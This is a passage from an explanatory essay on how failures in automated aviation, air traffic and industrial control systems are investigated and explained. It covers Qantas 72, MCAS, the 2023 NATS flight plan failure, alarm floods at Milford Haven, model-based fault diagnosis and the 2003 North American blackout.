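Outside interference had seemed plausible because all three failures occurred within 1,000 km of Learmonth, Western Australia, which is near a powerful naval radio transmitter. The ATSB calculated that the transmitter would have induced 0.0059 milliamperes in the wiring on flight 72. The unit had to be designed to withstand 150 milliamperes, about 25,000 times as much. In May 2009, investigators took the same aircraft back to the area for about two hours with sensors on board, and the ATSB reported no anomalous results.

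The repeat failure was an important clue. If all of the roughly 8,000 units of this model had been equally likely to fail, the chance that any two of the three failures would involve the same unit would have been only about 3 in 8,000. The ATSB concluded that something in the hardware of the affected units probably made them vulnerable to a rare trigger. Their processor modules came from adjacent production batches, but Northrop Grumman had no record of which batches of chips were in which module, so nobody could identify other units with the same weakness.

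Whether a particle strike caused the failure stayed unresolved partly because a test was not run. An expert told the ATSB that the best test would be to expose the affected units to neutrons with a wide range of energies. Both manufacturers thought this was not worthwhile because earlier tests had already shown some sensitivity to particles, newer units could correct memory errors, and more common failures might stop a unit before the rare one appeared. The ATSB's *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) susceptibility to single event effects* also treats the model's sensitivity as established. The manufacturers' reasons make sense if the aim is prevention, but the decision left the most interesting candidate cause untested. Some later accounts leave out this uncertainty. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from a Belgian centre for solar research, wrongly reports that the ATSB considered a particle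 strike extremely unlikely.

### Fixes before explanations

Airbus acted before investigators knew the cause. Eight days after the accident, it told A330 crews to switch off a sensor unit of this type if a certain warning appeared, according to the ATSB's (2011) record of safety actions. When the fault recurred in December 2008, the crew switched off the false air data after only 24 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then revised the procedure again. By November 2009, two years before the final report, all of Qantas's A330s had new software without the 1.2-second memory.

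These measures worked because removing one of an accident's necessary conditions is enough to prevent it. Airbus could stop its computers from acting on spikes without knowing where the spikes came from. Northrop Grumman could do little to prevent the spikes without knowing how they arose, but it changed the unit's self-tests to make them more likely to detect the fault.

The same thing happened on a larger scale after JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down on 30 October 2025. By 1 December, three days after the emergency orders to remove software version L104, fewer than 100 aircraft were still grounded, according to SIDC. Going back to an older version requires even less understanding than writing a new rule, because engineers only need to know that the weakness arrived with the update.

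Airbus reached its radiation explanation by elimination. It ran possible scenarios on a simulator connected to real flight computers and hydraulic parts, and ruled out all of them except a particle flipping a bit. This kind of argument works only if the list of scenarios includes the real cause. The ATSB had also ruled out every candidate except particles, but it declined to name them as the trigger. Unlike the ATSB, Airbus needed only enough confidence to order a precaution, and a mistaken precaution would have led to some cancelled flights.

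Most space-weather experts doubt that the radiation came from the sun, because no burst of solar protons was under way on 30 October. They think a cosmic ray is more likely, though the fix is the same either way. A solar storm on 11 November raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level while many aircraft were still flying with L104. Their fault records from that day could help test Airbus's explanation.

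A particle would explain only part of the event. Daniels points out that airliners typically have memory that corrects flipped bits, though this does not protect data inside the processor. The main defence is to have several channels do the same calculation, so that the others outvote a corrupted one. To explain the event fully, the NTSB must therefore also find out why this defence did not stop the false command. Its investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026.

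### What counts as a cause

The ATSB uses a counterfactual test to define a "contributing safety factor". Without the factor, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have done less harm, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed.

Why-Because Analysis, developed by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and his colleagues at Bielefeld University in the 1990s, applies the test more strictly. The analyst lists the relevant facts and, for each pair, draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second would not have occurred without the first, with everything else kept as similar as possible. Ladkin took this way of judging counterfactuals from the philosopher David Lewis. The analyst then checks whether the factors that point to an event were together enough to produce it, since if they were not, the list is incomplete.

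The spikes pass the test for the first pitch-down of Qantas 72, because without them the computers would have used a correct angle. The 1.2-second memory also passes. The false stall warnings in the cockpit fail the test, although they also came before the pitch-down. They were another effect of the faulty unit, and even without them the computers would have used the false angle.

The second check shows that a faulty unit and a flawed rule were not enough to push the nose down. In September 2006 the same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft, whose computers followed the same rule, and the nose had stayed up. The explanation must also include the timing of the spikes, because the nose would drop only if one spike was present 1.2 seconds after another began.

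The answers also depend on how precisely the analyst describes the event. Stall protection supplied 4° of the first elevator movement. According to Airbus's reconstruction, the other function alone produced the largest elevator movement of the second pitch-down. So the aircraft could have pitched down without stall protection, but not as violently as it did the first time. If the analyst is explaining the injuries rather than the aircraft's movement, the unfastened seat belts are also causes.

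The test is less conclusive for earlier events. If the sensor unit's failure analysis had listed repeated spikes, Airbus might have found the flaw in 1992. But Airbus had already considered spikes and decided they were harmless, so it might have missed the flaw anyway.

The test also does not show where to stop. Galison, in *An Accident of History*, illustrates this with Air Florida flight 90, which crashed in Washington in January 1982 after taking off in snow. Ice had blocked a pressure probe, so a gauge overstated engine power, and there was also ice on the wings. Simulator tests showed that neither problem alone was fatal, but the two together reproduced the crash. The NTSB then asked why the wings were icy and found, among other things, that a non-standard nozzle on a de-icing truck had delivered a mixture with 18% antifreeze instead of 30%. Galison asks whether the clerk who bought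 the nozzle was then responsible. He argues that accident reports are always pulled both towards a single decisive act and towards an ever wider set of conditions.

### Leveson's objection to causal chains

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to explaining accidents as chains of events. Investigators who follow events backwards have to stop somewhere, and she argues that they tend to stop at something familiar, something easy to fix or someone they can blame. Calling that point the "root cause" then discourages them from looking further. She also argues that chains work best for accidents caused by broken parts, whereas complex systems can have accidents in which the parts do what their designers specified. Qantas 72 partly fits this description, because the flight computers followed their rule exactly. The sensor unit did malfunction, but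 its failure rate was within the permitted limit.

Her alternative, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst begins with the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it, which here might be that the computers must not push the nose down unless the angle of attack is actually too high. The analyst then maps who or what was supposed to enforce it, from the software up through the designers to the regulator, and asks what each was responsible for, what it did, and what information made this seem reasonable at the time. Finally, the analyst looks for weaknesses in the whole arrangement, such as poor communication or gradual change, and makes recommendations.

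An investigator applying CAST to Qantas 72 would look at the gaps between organisations. Airbus gave the maker of the sensor unit a specification of what data to supply, but not of how other systems would use them, so the people who knew most about how the unit could fail had little reason to think a burst of brief spikes was especially dangerous. Airbus's designers knew from experience that spikes occurred, but had seen very few on any one flight. European regulators told the ATSB that they would not normally have looked closely at a change like the one made in 1991, because manufacturers generally presented only the final design. With CAST, an investigator can explain why all three saw things as they did without blaming any of them.

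However, all of these facts come from the ATSB's report, in which the ATSB also calls for research into how engineers review designs and why they miss errors. A thorough investigation based on counterfactuals can therefore cover much of what Leveson wants. CAST has the advantage of requiring analysts to examine these relationships every time. Otherwise, whether they are examined depends on how far the investigators choose to go.

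Being this thorough takes a lot of work, because analysts need to learn what people in several organisations knew and why they acted as they did. For Qantas 72, some of the decisions were 17 years old. Few minor incidents would justify such an effort. Leveson responds that organisations which fix only the immediate cause of each accident end up dealing with one accident after another.

A harder problem is that there may always be another contributing factor to examine. A government oversees the regulator, and competitors and customers influence the manufacturer. A list of everything that contributed may also not show what to change first. Any investigator has to set a limit, including those who now examine the behaviour of AI agents. The preventive aim of Annex 13 suggests stopping once someone can make a change that would keep the accident from happening again, and going further only if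 that is likely to prevent other accidents. By this standard, the ATSB's explanation of the flight computers was complete because it showed Airbus which rule to remove, but its explanation of the sensor unit was incomplete because the units already in service could still produce the same spikes.

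## How do pilots and air traffic engineers find out what a system is doing as it runs?

The ATSB had three years to explain Qantas 72, but people operating a system may have only seconds or hours to work out what it is doing from displays, manuals and memory. In the 1980s, the researcher Earl Wiener observed airline crews as highly automated cockpits came into service. He reported that the questions they most often asked about the automation were what it was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next.

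### Automation surprises

Many of these questions concerned the flight management system, a computer that can fly a whole programmed route. Pilots can type in the route or select simpler targets, such as a heading or an altitude. The system has many modes, which are settings that determine its goal and how it responds to a command. It can change modes without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude. Researchers use the term "mode awareness" to mean knowing which mode is active and what the system will do next. They call it an "automation surprise" when the automation does something the crew did not expect.

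Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, first collected pilots' reports of such surprises and watched pilots train for a more automated cockpit. They found that pilots became good at standard tasks, but even experienced pilots did not fully understand how the system worked.

Sarter and Woods then designed an experiment around the situations that had caused trouble. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer recorded what each pilot did. The pilots also answered questions during quiet parts of the flight.

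Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a landing approach. More than 14 had trouble predicting which modes the display would show during takeoff, or explaining how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on.

The second of these could matter a great deal in a real emergency. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the thrust levers towards the takeoff setting. If a pilot pulls them back without first switching off the automatic throttle, they move forward again. At 64 knots and above, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. The display labels each phase differently, so the pilots could have worked out the answer from it if they had known what the labels implied.

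Sarter and Woods blamed both pilots' incomplete knowledge and weak feedback from the displays. In one of their test situations, the aircraft loses the radio signal that guides its descent to the runway. If this happens above 1,500 feet, the aircraft keeps descending at its current rate. The guidance symbols disappear from the main display and a warning flag appears only on a standby instrument, so the pilot has to notice that something is missing.

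The experiment was small, and Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected to be difficult, so the results do not show how often pilots misunderstand the automation on ordinary flights. A larger study also found that understanding depended heavily on the situation. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. The share who explained an event completely and correctly ranged from 19% to 86%.

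One response is to train pilots on each event that confuses them. But *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, which draws on several of Sarter and Woods's studies, argues that the difficulties are "more than a series of individual glitches". Pilots can also avoid the modes they don't understand. This works on most flights but gives them little reason to learn more.

### A test for displays and manuals

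Asaf Degani, a researcher at NASA, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, developed a formal test of whether a display and a manual give users enough information. An analyst writes a machine model, which contains every internal mode and every event that switches the machine from one mode to another. The analyst also writes a user model, which contains only the modes and changes a person could learn from the manual and the display. The analyst then runs both models through every possible sequence of events.

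The display and manual fail if the models ever differ on something the user needs to know. For example, the user may think the machine is in one mode when it is in another, or expect a change that the machine will not make.

Consider an invented autopilot with three modes:

| Internal mode | Display | What the aircraft does at the selected altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Level flight | LEVEL | Stays level |
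| Limited climb | CLIMB | Levels off |
| Open climb | CLIMB | Keeps climbing |

According to the manual, when the pilot presses the climb button, the aircraft climbs to the selected altitude and levels off. The manual does not mention that the autopilot changes from limited to open climb if the pilot turns the wheel that sets the rate of climb.

A pilot flying level at 10,000 feet selects 14,000 and presses the button. The machine model moves to limited climb and the user model to "climb", so the two match. At 12,000 feet she turns the wheel to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. This puts the machine in open climb, which does not stop at the selected altitude, but neither the display nor the user model changes. At 14,000 feet the user model moves to "level" while the machine keeps climbing. If she takes a minute to notice, she will be 1,500 feet too high, and controllers often keep aircraft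 only 1,000 feet apart vertically.

The designers could fix this by giving open climb its own label. They could instead describe the wheel's effect in the manual. The autopilot would then pass the test, but the pilot would have to remember that she had turned the wheel, or know that her colleague had. Removing open climb would be even safer if nobody needed it.

An analyst can use the test to find information that the designers could safely leave out of the display. For example, if two computers can each run the limited climb in exactly the same way, the pilot does not need to know which one is active.

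Degani and Heymann also applied their method to a modern airliner's autopilot. They found a similar ambiguity when a pilot selected a new altitude while the aircraft was levelling off.

The test's main limitation is that it assumes a user who knows the manual perfectly and never misses a change on the display. In the takeoff question in Sarter and Woods's experiment, most of the pilots had trouble even though the label distinguished the two phases. The test therefore identifies displays that will mislead even a perfect pilot, but a display that passes may still mislead real pilots. The test also deals mainly with what the machine is doing and will do next, not with why.

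### The function Boeing left out of the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down during manual flight by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing added MCAS because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. The function relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual or training.

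On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS repeatedly after takeoff from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the sea and all 189 people on board died.

Boeing thought that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because they already had a procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser, one that moves when it should not. They would cut the power to its motor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command as the same problem and respond quickly. In Degani and Heymann's terms, Boeing merged two states because the same action would deal with both. That is legitimate only if pilots can recognise either state as one that calls for the action. A typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about nine seconds, stopped, and could start again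 after the pilot had corrected it.

In 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested its assumption about pilots' responses in a simulator that reproduced only the stabiliser movement, not the sensor failure that could cause it. On the accident flights, the false readings also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. Operators of industrial plants face a more extreme form of this problem, called alarm floods.

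Indonesian investigators also criticised the assumption, the reliance on a single sensor and the missing information. They found that the Lion Air crew did not know how different pilots had handled the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening. Those pilots had cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. They reported the airspeed and altitude warnings to the technicians, but not the shaking column or their use of the cut-off switches, which would have been the most useful facts for the next crew.

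After the accident, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded them of the procedure. On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut the power to the motor, but they were flying so fast that the force of the air made it very hard to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The NTSB later complained that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their management of speed. Even so, besides knowing that MCAS existed, the crew needed to know when the procedure would stop working.

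### One flight plan and two places called DVL

Engineers on the ground usually have more time than pilots. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, Britain's system for processing flight plans stopped. Engineers needed more than four hours to work out how to get it running again. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). NATS, which provides air traffic control over the UK, published its own investigation.

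An airline files a flight plan that lists the main waypoints (named positions) along the route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, adds more waypoints and sends NATS a file with both the original plan and the longer list. A NATS program called FPRSA-R then extracts the part of the route that crosses UK airspace.

The plan that morning was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The program used the longer list to work out that the aircraft would enter UK airspace at APSOV and leave at SITET. It found APSOV in the airline's plan but not SITET, so it searched for ETRAT, the next waypoint after the exit, but that was missing too. It then searched for DVL, the code for Deauville in France, and found a match. But the DVL in the airline's plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.

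The program now had a flight that left the UK long before entering it. It raised a critical exception, an error it had no other way to handle, and put itself into maintenance mode so that it could not send false data to controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan, and stopped too. All this took less than 20 seconds.

NATS identified six conditions that had to occur together:

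| Condition | On this flight |
|---|---|
| Two waypoints on the route have the same name | Both are DVL |
| They lie outside the UK, on either side of it | North Dakota and France |
| One is close to the point where the flight leaves UK airspace | Deauville comes two waypoints after SITET |
| The airline's plan includes the first one | It includes Devil's Lake |
| The airline's plan leaves out the second one | Only the longer list has Deauville |
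| The airline's plan leaves out the UK exit point | Only the longer list has SITET |

If any one of these six conditions had been missing, the program would have processed the plan normally. NATS calls the six a minimum. On this flight, the failure also required the airline's plan to leave out ETRAT, because the search would otherwise have ended there.

### Six hours to recovery

The log recorded the time of the failure and data showing a problem, but it did not identify the flight plan. The engineers on site followed their usual procedure and restarted the software, which did not help.

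The plan was still waiting in the switch that passes messages to FPRSA-R. The switch would delete a message only after FPRSA-R confirmed that it had dealt with it, which FPRSA-R could not do in maintenance mode. Each time the connection came back, the switch sent the same plan and FPRSA-R stopped again.

Following standard procedure, an operator had set up a "pause queue" in the switch, which held back new messages but not the one already at the front of the "pending queue". The staff believed that the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan and looked for a more complicated fault inside FPRSA-R. They had treated two different states of the switch as one, which is the kind of error that Degani and Heymann's test is designed to catch.

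| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The main system and the backup stop |
| 08:59 | An engineer on site tries to restart the software |
| 09:06 | The team contacts the on-call specialist, who is at home |
| 10:12 | The specialist agrees to come in |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives after a journey through heavy traffic |
| 11:53 | The team contacts NATS's own expert on FPRSA-R |
| 12:39 | The expert calls the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft |
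| 12:58 | The supplier tells the operator how to isolate the waiting messages |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last flight restrictions end |

The supplier had made both systems and knew how they worked together. It found a way to recover in 19 minutes, although nobody yet knew why the plan had caused the error. Recovery then took another hour and a half, partly because the engineers had restarted the system on a server without the password database, so the specialist's correct password did not work.

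Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Controllers had a four-hour store of processed plans, but these went out of date as flights changed. NATS therefore had to limit traffic from 11:00, well before the store ran out.

Some smaller airports first learned of the failure from BBC News, and NATS held its first conference call with its airline and airport customers more than three hours after the failure began. Gatwick recorded being told at 11:40, an hour before anyone called the supplier, that NATS had identified the fault. Airlines told the CAA panel that even an uncertain early warning would have helped them prepare, but NATS was concerned that such warnings might cause more disruption than they prevented.

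### NATS and the panel disagree

NATS accepts that calling the supplier earlier would probably have shortened the failure, but it lists the fact that staff followed the escalation procedure as one of the day's positive outcomes. The panel says this procedure contributed to the delay, because for more than three hours it kept the engineers from asking NATS's own expert for help.

NATS calculates that without the specialist's journey, the solution would have come at 11:23, too late to avoid restrictions. This assumes that the engineers would still have taken every other step in the same order. If they had called the supplier at 09:06 and the rest had taken as long as it did, automatic processing would have resumed at about 10:54. It would probably have taken longer, since the supplier said that the engineers' earlier work had helped it eliminate several causes. But even a much slower recovery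 would have avoided the severe restrictions that began at 12:30.

NATS also defends the decision to let the program stop. The program could not tell whether one plan or many were faulty, and a controller without a flight's data may be unable to handle that flight safely. The panel accepts that the failure caused no safety incidents, but maintains that the program should have been designed to set the bad plan aside. The supplier conceded that, in hindsight, the backup should not have received a plan that had already stopped the main system. Both companies said that the backup was mainly there for hardware faults, where running identical software is no disadvantage.

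The program should never have matched the wrong DVL. NATS had written a guide to extracting the UK part of a route, and one step would have prevented the error by ignoring duplicate waypoints that came before the entry to UK airspace. The supplier missed that step when it wrote the code. NATS admits that it had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement. Traceability does little to catch such an omission, because its links start from the requirements.

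NATS saw no need to change how it specifies software, since nobody can test every combination of inputs. The panel replied that testers did not have to foresee the case, because the guide already described it. The panel recommended a review of how NATS makes sure that software meets its requirements.

In June 2024, nine months after the failure, a NATS engineer ran the same flight plan through the original 2018 software, which did not stop. That version lacked the same step, but a separate check detected that the result made no sense and sent the plan to staff for manual processing. The supplier had left this check out when it rewrote much of the code in 2021. NATS could not have noticed the omission because it had not known that the check existed.

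The missing step was therefore necessary for the failure but not sufficient, because the program also had to lack the later check. Between 2018 and 2021 the program could have received such a plan and carried on working, which undermines an argument NATS (2023) made in its preliminary report in the first week. NATS reasoned that it was "certain" no such plan had ever been filed, because the main system and the backup had never both failed before. NATS now states that the 2018 to 2021 versions never received one, and still cites 15 million flight plans over five years as a measure of how rare the problem was. That may be a fair measure of how rare such plans are, but the version that failed was in use for only about two of those years.

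NATS concluded that the discovery did not significantly change its findings. The CAA panel agreed that its own report could stand, but thought that the new facts strengthened several of its recommendations. One of these concerned the lack of an overall map of NATS's roughly 270 systems, which had left the engineers unsure which networks were connected to which system. NATS had classed this as a minor finding and called it "effectively impossible" to keep such a map up to date, but the panel considered the finding major. People had written every rule that FPRSA-R and the switch followed, and the panel found that both had worked as designed. If NATS is right that such a map can't be kept up to date, its engineers may still be unable to explain how its systems behave together when something goes wrong, even though every part is specified.

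## How are alarms, plant failures and blackouts explained in industrial control?

The people who run a refinery or a power grid work in a control room, often far from the equipment. Sensors send them temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. Controllers, which are mostly small computers, compare these readings with the values operators have set and adjust valves or motors to reduce the difference. If a reading passes a danger limit, an interlock automatically shuts the equipment down. Alarms usually sound before a reading reaches that limit, so that an operator can act before the equipment shuts down.

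A database called a historian stores the readings. Many historians sample once a second or less often and save space by storing a new value only when the reading has changed by more than a set amount. An engineer can use this record to see that a tank slowly overfilled during the night, but may not be able to tell which of two switches opened first if both opened between samples.

### Which fault came first

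Suppose the oil pump on a large compressor fails. The oil pressure drops and an interlock stops the compressor. Within a second the gas flow, the outlet pressure and the motor current all fall too, and each sets off its own alarm. The operator sees four alarms and has to work out which one matters.

A first-out alarm panel solves this for a small group of signals. The panel marks the first signal to arrive, for example with a different flashing pattern, and keeps the mark until someone resets it. Here the operator would see that low oil pressure came first. She would still not know why the pressure was low, or whether it was low at all, since a broken sensor would produce the same display.

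Power stations and substations have too many signals for a panel like this, so engineers install sequence-of-events recorders, which log every change of state, such as a breaker opening, usually to the nearest thousandth of a second. The timing has to be this precise because protective equipment can react to an electrical fault within a few hundredths of a second.

Clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order. For example, a substation's recorder might show a line disconnecting at 100 milliseconds past noon, and a power station's recorder might show a generator disconnecting at 160 milliseconds past. Losing the line would seem to have caused the loss of the generator. But if the power station's clock is 90 milliseconds fast, the generator really disconnected at 70 milliseconds past noon, before the line, and the explanation has to be reversed. If each clock may be wrong by up to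 50 milliseconds in either direction, recorded times alone can't establish the order of two events that appear less than 100 milliseconds apart. Engineers can avoid most of these errors by setting all the clocks from satellite signals.

Even with perfect clocks, an earlier event may not have caused a later one. The engineer still has to apply the counterfactual test, which requires knowing how the equipment works.

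### Milford Haven and the alarm flood

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed most of its processing units. Staff tried to keep one unit, the catalytic cracker, running. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and the damage cost about £48 million to repair.

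*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that liquid was flowing into a distillation column but could not get out, because a valve was shut. The control system showed the valve as open. The column filled up, and liquid went through the relief valves into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. There it overfilled a drum and broke the corroded outlet pipe. The company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

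The operators had hours to notice that the column was filling, but their screens gave no overview of the process. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. Even at 30 seconds of one person's attention per alarm, this would have taken the two of them well over an hour. The priorities did little to help them choose which alarms to handle first, because 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms had high priority, although many only gave information.

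Engineers call these events alarm floods, and two widely used documents set targets for preventing them. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. Their main figures are per operator.

| Measure | Target or limit |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes is acceptable, and about 2 is the most an operator can manage |
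| Start of a flood (ISA-18.2) | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset (EEMUA 191) | Fewer than 10 is manageable, and more than 100 is excessive |
| Share of alarms at each priority | About 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low |

At Milford Haven, alarms came at a rate of 250 in 10 minutes. Even if the two operators had split them equally, each would have had 125, more than 12 times the number at which an alarm flood begins.

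To meet the targets, a plant's staff go through its alarms one by one, a process called alarm rationalisation. For each alarm they write down the likely cause, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long she has. They use the consequence and the available time to set the priority. An entry for the flare drum might read: "High level. Liquid is arriving faster than the pumps remove it. It may enter the flare line within 15 minutes. Start the second pump and reduce the feed." If the team cannot think of anything the operator should do, the signal should not be an alarm, though the historian can still store it. The IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, drew similar lessons from Milford Haven and recommends documenting the response to each alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what one operator can monitor effectively.

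A rationalised alarm is an explanation that engineers write in advance for an operator who will have little time to read it. It works well when one thing goes wrong, but in a large upset dozens of justified alarms may sound at once. Some plants therefore hide alarms that follow predictably from another event, such as the low-flow alarm on a compressor that has just stopped. This reduces the number of alarms, but the designers have to be right about which ones the operator can do without. If a second fault triggers one of the hidden alarms, the operator will not see it.

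### Comparing readings with a model

An alarm on a single reading would not have revealed the shut valve at Milford Haven, because the valve's reading looked normal. It contradicted other readings only when they were taken together, since the column's outlet was supposedly open and liquid was entering the column, but almost none was coming out. Automated fault diagnosis looks for such contradictions. A program uses a model of the plant to predict each measurement from the others, then subtracts the prediction from the measured value. The difference, called a residual, should stay near zero while everything works, and different faults should push different residuals away from zero.

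Take a water tank that holds 1,000 litres for each metre of depth. It has a meter on the inlet pipe, a meter on the outlet, a level sensor, and an outlet valve that a controller can open by any amount. The outflow in litres per minute is

100 × valve opening × √(level in metres).

With the valve half open and the level at 4 metres, 100 litres flow out each minute. If 100 litres also flow in, the level stays the same. The program calculates two residuals:

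- Balance residual: the measured change in the tank's contents, minus the change that the two flow meters imply.
- Valve residual: the measured outflow, minus the outflow that the formula gives for the commanded opening and the measured level.

Now consider three faults. In the first, the inlet pipe leaks between its meter and the tank and loses 20 litres a minute. In the second, the valve sticks at half open when the controller tells it to open to three-quarters. In the third, the level sensor drifts, so that its reading falls by 2 centimetres a minute while the real level stays at 4 metres. After half an hour the residuals, in litres per minute, are:

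| Fault | Balance residual | Valve residual |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | −20 | 0 |
| Stuck valve | 0 | −50 |
| Drifting level sensor | −20 | +8 |

The stuck valve lets out 100 litres a minute when the formula predicts 150, but all the water is accounted for, so the balance residual stays at zero. The leak disturbs only the balance residual, because water disappears but the valve opens as commanded. The drifting sensor disturbs both residuals, because the program uses the level in both calculations. By then the sensor reads 3.4 metres, for which the formula predicts an outflow of 92 litres a minute, but the outlet meter still measures 100.

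The program needs time to tell the leak from the drifting sensor. After one minute the sensor is wrong by 2 centimetres, which changes the predicted outflow by a quarter of a litre a minute. If normal measurement errors can reach 5 litres a minute, the program must ignore any valve residual smaller than that. The two faults then look the same for about 20 minutes. A lower threshold would separate them sooner but cause more false alarms.

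Residuals can also reveal a fault that a controller's corrections mask. If a controller keeps the level at 4 metres, it responds to the leak by closing the valve until 80 litres a minute flow through it. The level stays steady, so no level alarm sounds. The balance residual is still −20, because the meters show 100 litres a minute going in and 80 coming out while the level stays the same.

Some faults cannot be told apart however long the program waits. Suppose the pipe is sound but the inlet meter reads 20 litres a minute too high. The meter shows 100 litres a minute while 80 reach the tank, as with the leak. The level, the outflow and both residuals also match the leak at every moment, so no calculation on these four signals can show whether the pipe or the meter needs repair.

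She needs another measurement that can distinguish a leak from a faulty meter. A second meter at the tank end of the pipe wouldn't help, because it would read 80 in both cases. A second meter next to the first would read 100 if the pipe leaked and 80 if the first meter were wrong. Looking for a puddle might be cheaper than installing a meter.

The method also depends on a correct model. If someone installs a larger outlet valve without updating the formula, the program will report a fault in a healthy plant. A mistake of this kind contributed to the North American blackout of 2003.

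### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. In its final report, published in April 2004, a joint US-Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to the area around Cleveland and Akron in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

At 14:14, the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working without showing the operators an error message. The rest of the computer system continued to collect data, so they could still look up the state of a line, but without alarms they thought they had no reason to.

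| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls |
| 14:41 | The server running it fails, and a backup takes over with the program still stalled |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server and think they have fixed it |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third does the same |
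| 15:42 | The operators realise that the alarms are not working |
| 16:05 | The loss of the Sammis–Star line sets off the uncontrollable cascade |

When the server failed at 14:41, an automatic page alerted the technicians, so they knew of a computer problem an hour before the operators realised that their alarms had failed. The technicians restarted the server and saw that its programs were running, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. Neighbouring companies also phoned to report signs of trouble. When one asked at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing had happened.

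The regional grid coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have provided a second check. MISO used a state estimator, a program that fits a model of the grid to thousands of measurements and checks how closely they match. Shortly after noon the mismatch became too large because the model still included a line that had gone out of service. An analyst switched off the program's automatic runs to find the error, corrected it, and forgot to switch them on again. After a colleague noticed, another line outage missing from the model caused the same problem. MISO did not get the estimator working properly again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

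The investigators had to work hard to establish the order of more than 800 events, most of which occurred within a few minutes. Some recorded times were wrong because computers had fallen behind in processing data or because nobody had set the clocks to the national standard. The task force recommended that regulators require synchronised recorders.

The alarm fault took longer to find. Engineers from General Electric, which made the software, and FirstEnergy spent weeks going through millions of lines of code. They found a race condition, an error that occurs only when two parts of a program act at almost exactly the same time. Both parts had written to the same data, and the damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a period of milliseconds, so the engineers had to add delays to the program to reproduce it. General Electric said the software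 had run for more than three million hours at its customers' sites without the problem appearing.

The software fault did not disconnect any lines, and the trees would have been too tall without it, but it may have kept the operators from preventing the blackout. The investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the cascade by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05. With working alarms, the operators would have had an hour after the first line failed to see that this was necessary. It is less certain that they would have acted, since the task force also found that FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own system and had not prepared its operators for such an emergency. The task force could therefore explain the blackout well without knowing about the race condition, though General Electric needed that detail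 to repair the software for its other customers.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 developed much faster. European law required ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, to set up a panel to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel had 49 members from grid operators, regulators and regional coordination centres, including the Spanish and Portuguese operators and regulators. Two experts from Austria and Hungary, whose grids the blackout had not affected, led the panel.

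The panel first collected data and reconstructed the sequence of events, which it published in October 2025 without an analysis of the causes. It then examined the causes and published its final report on 20 March 2026.

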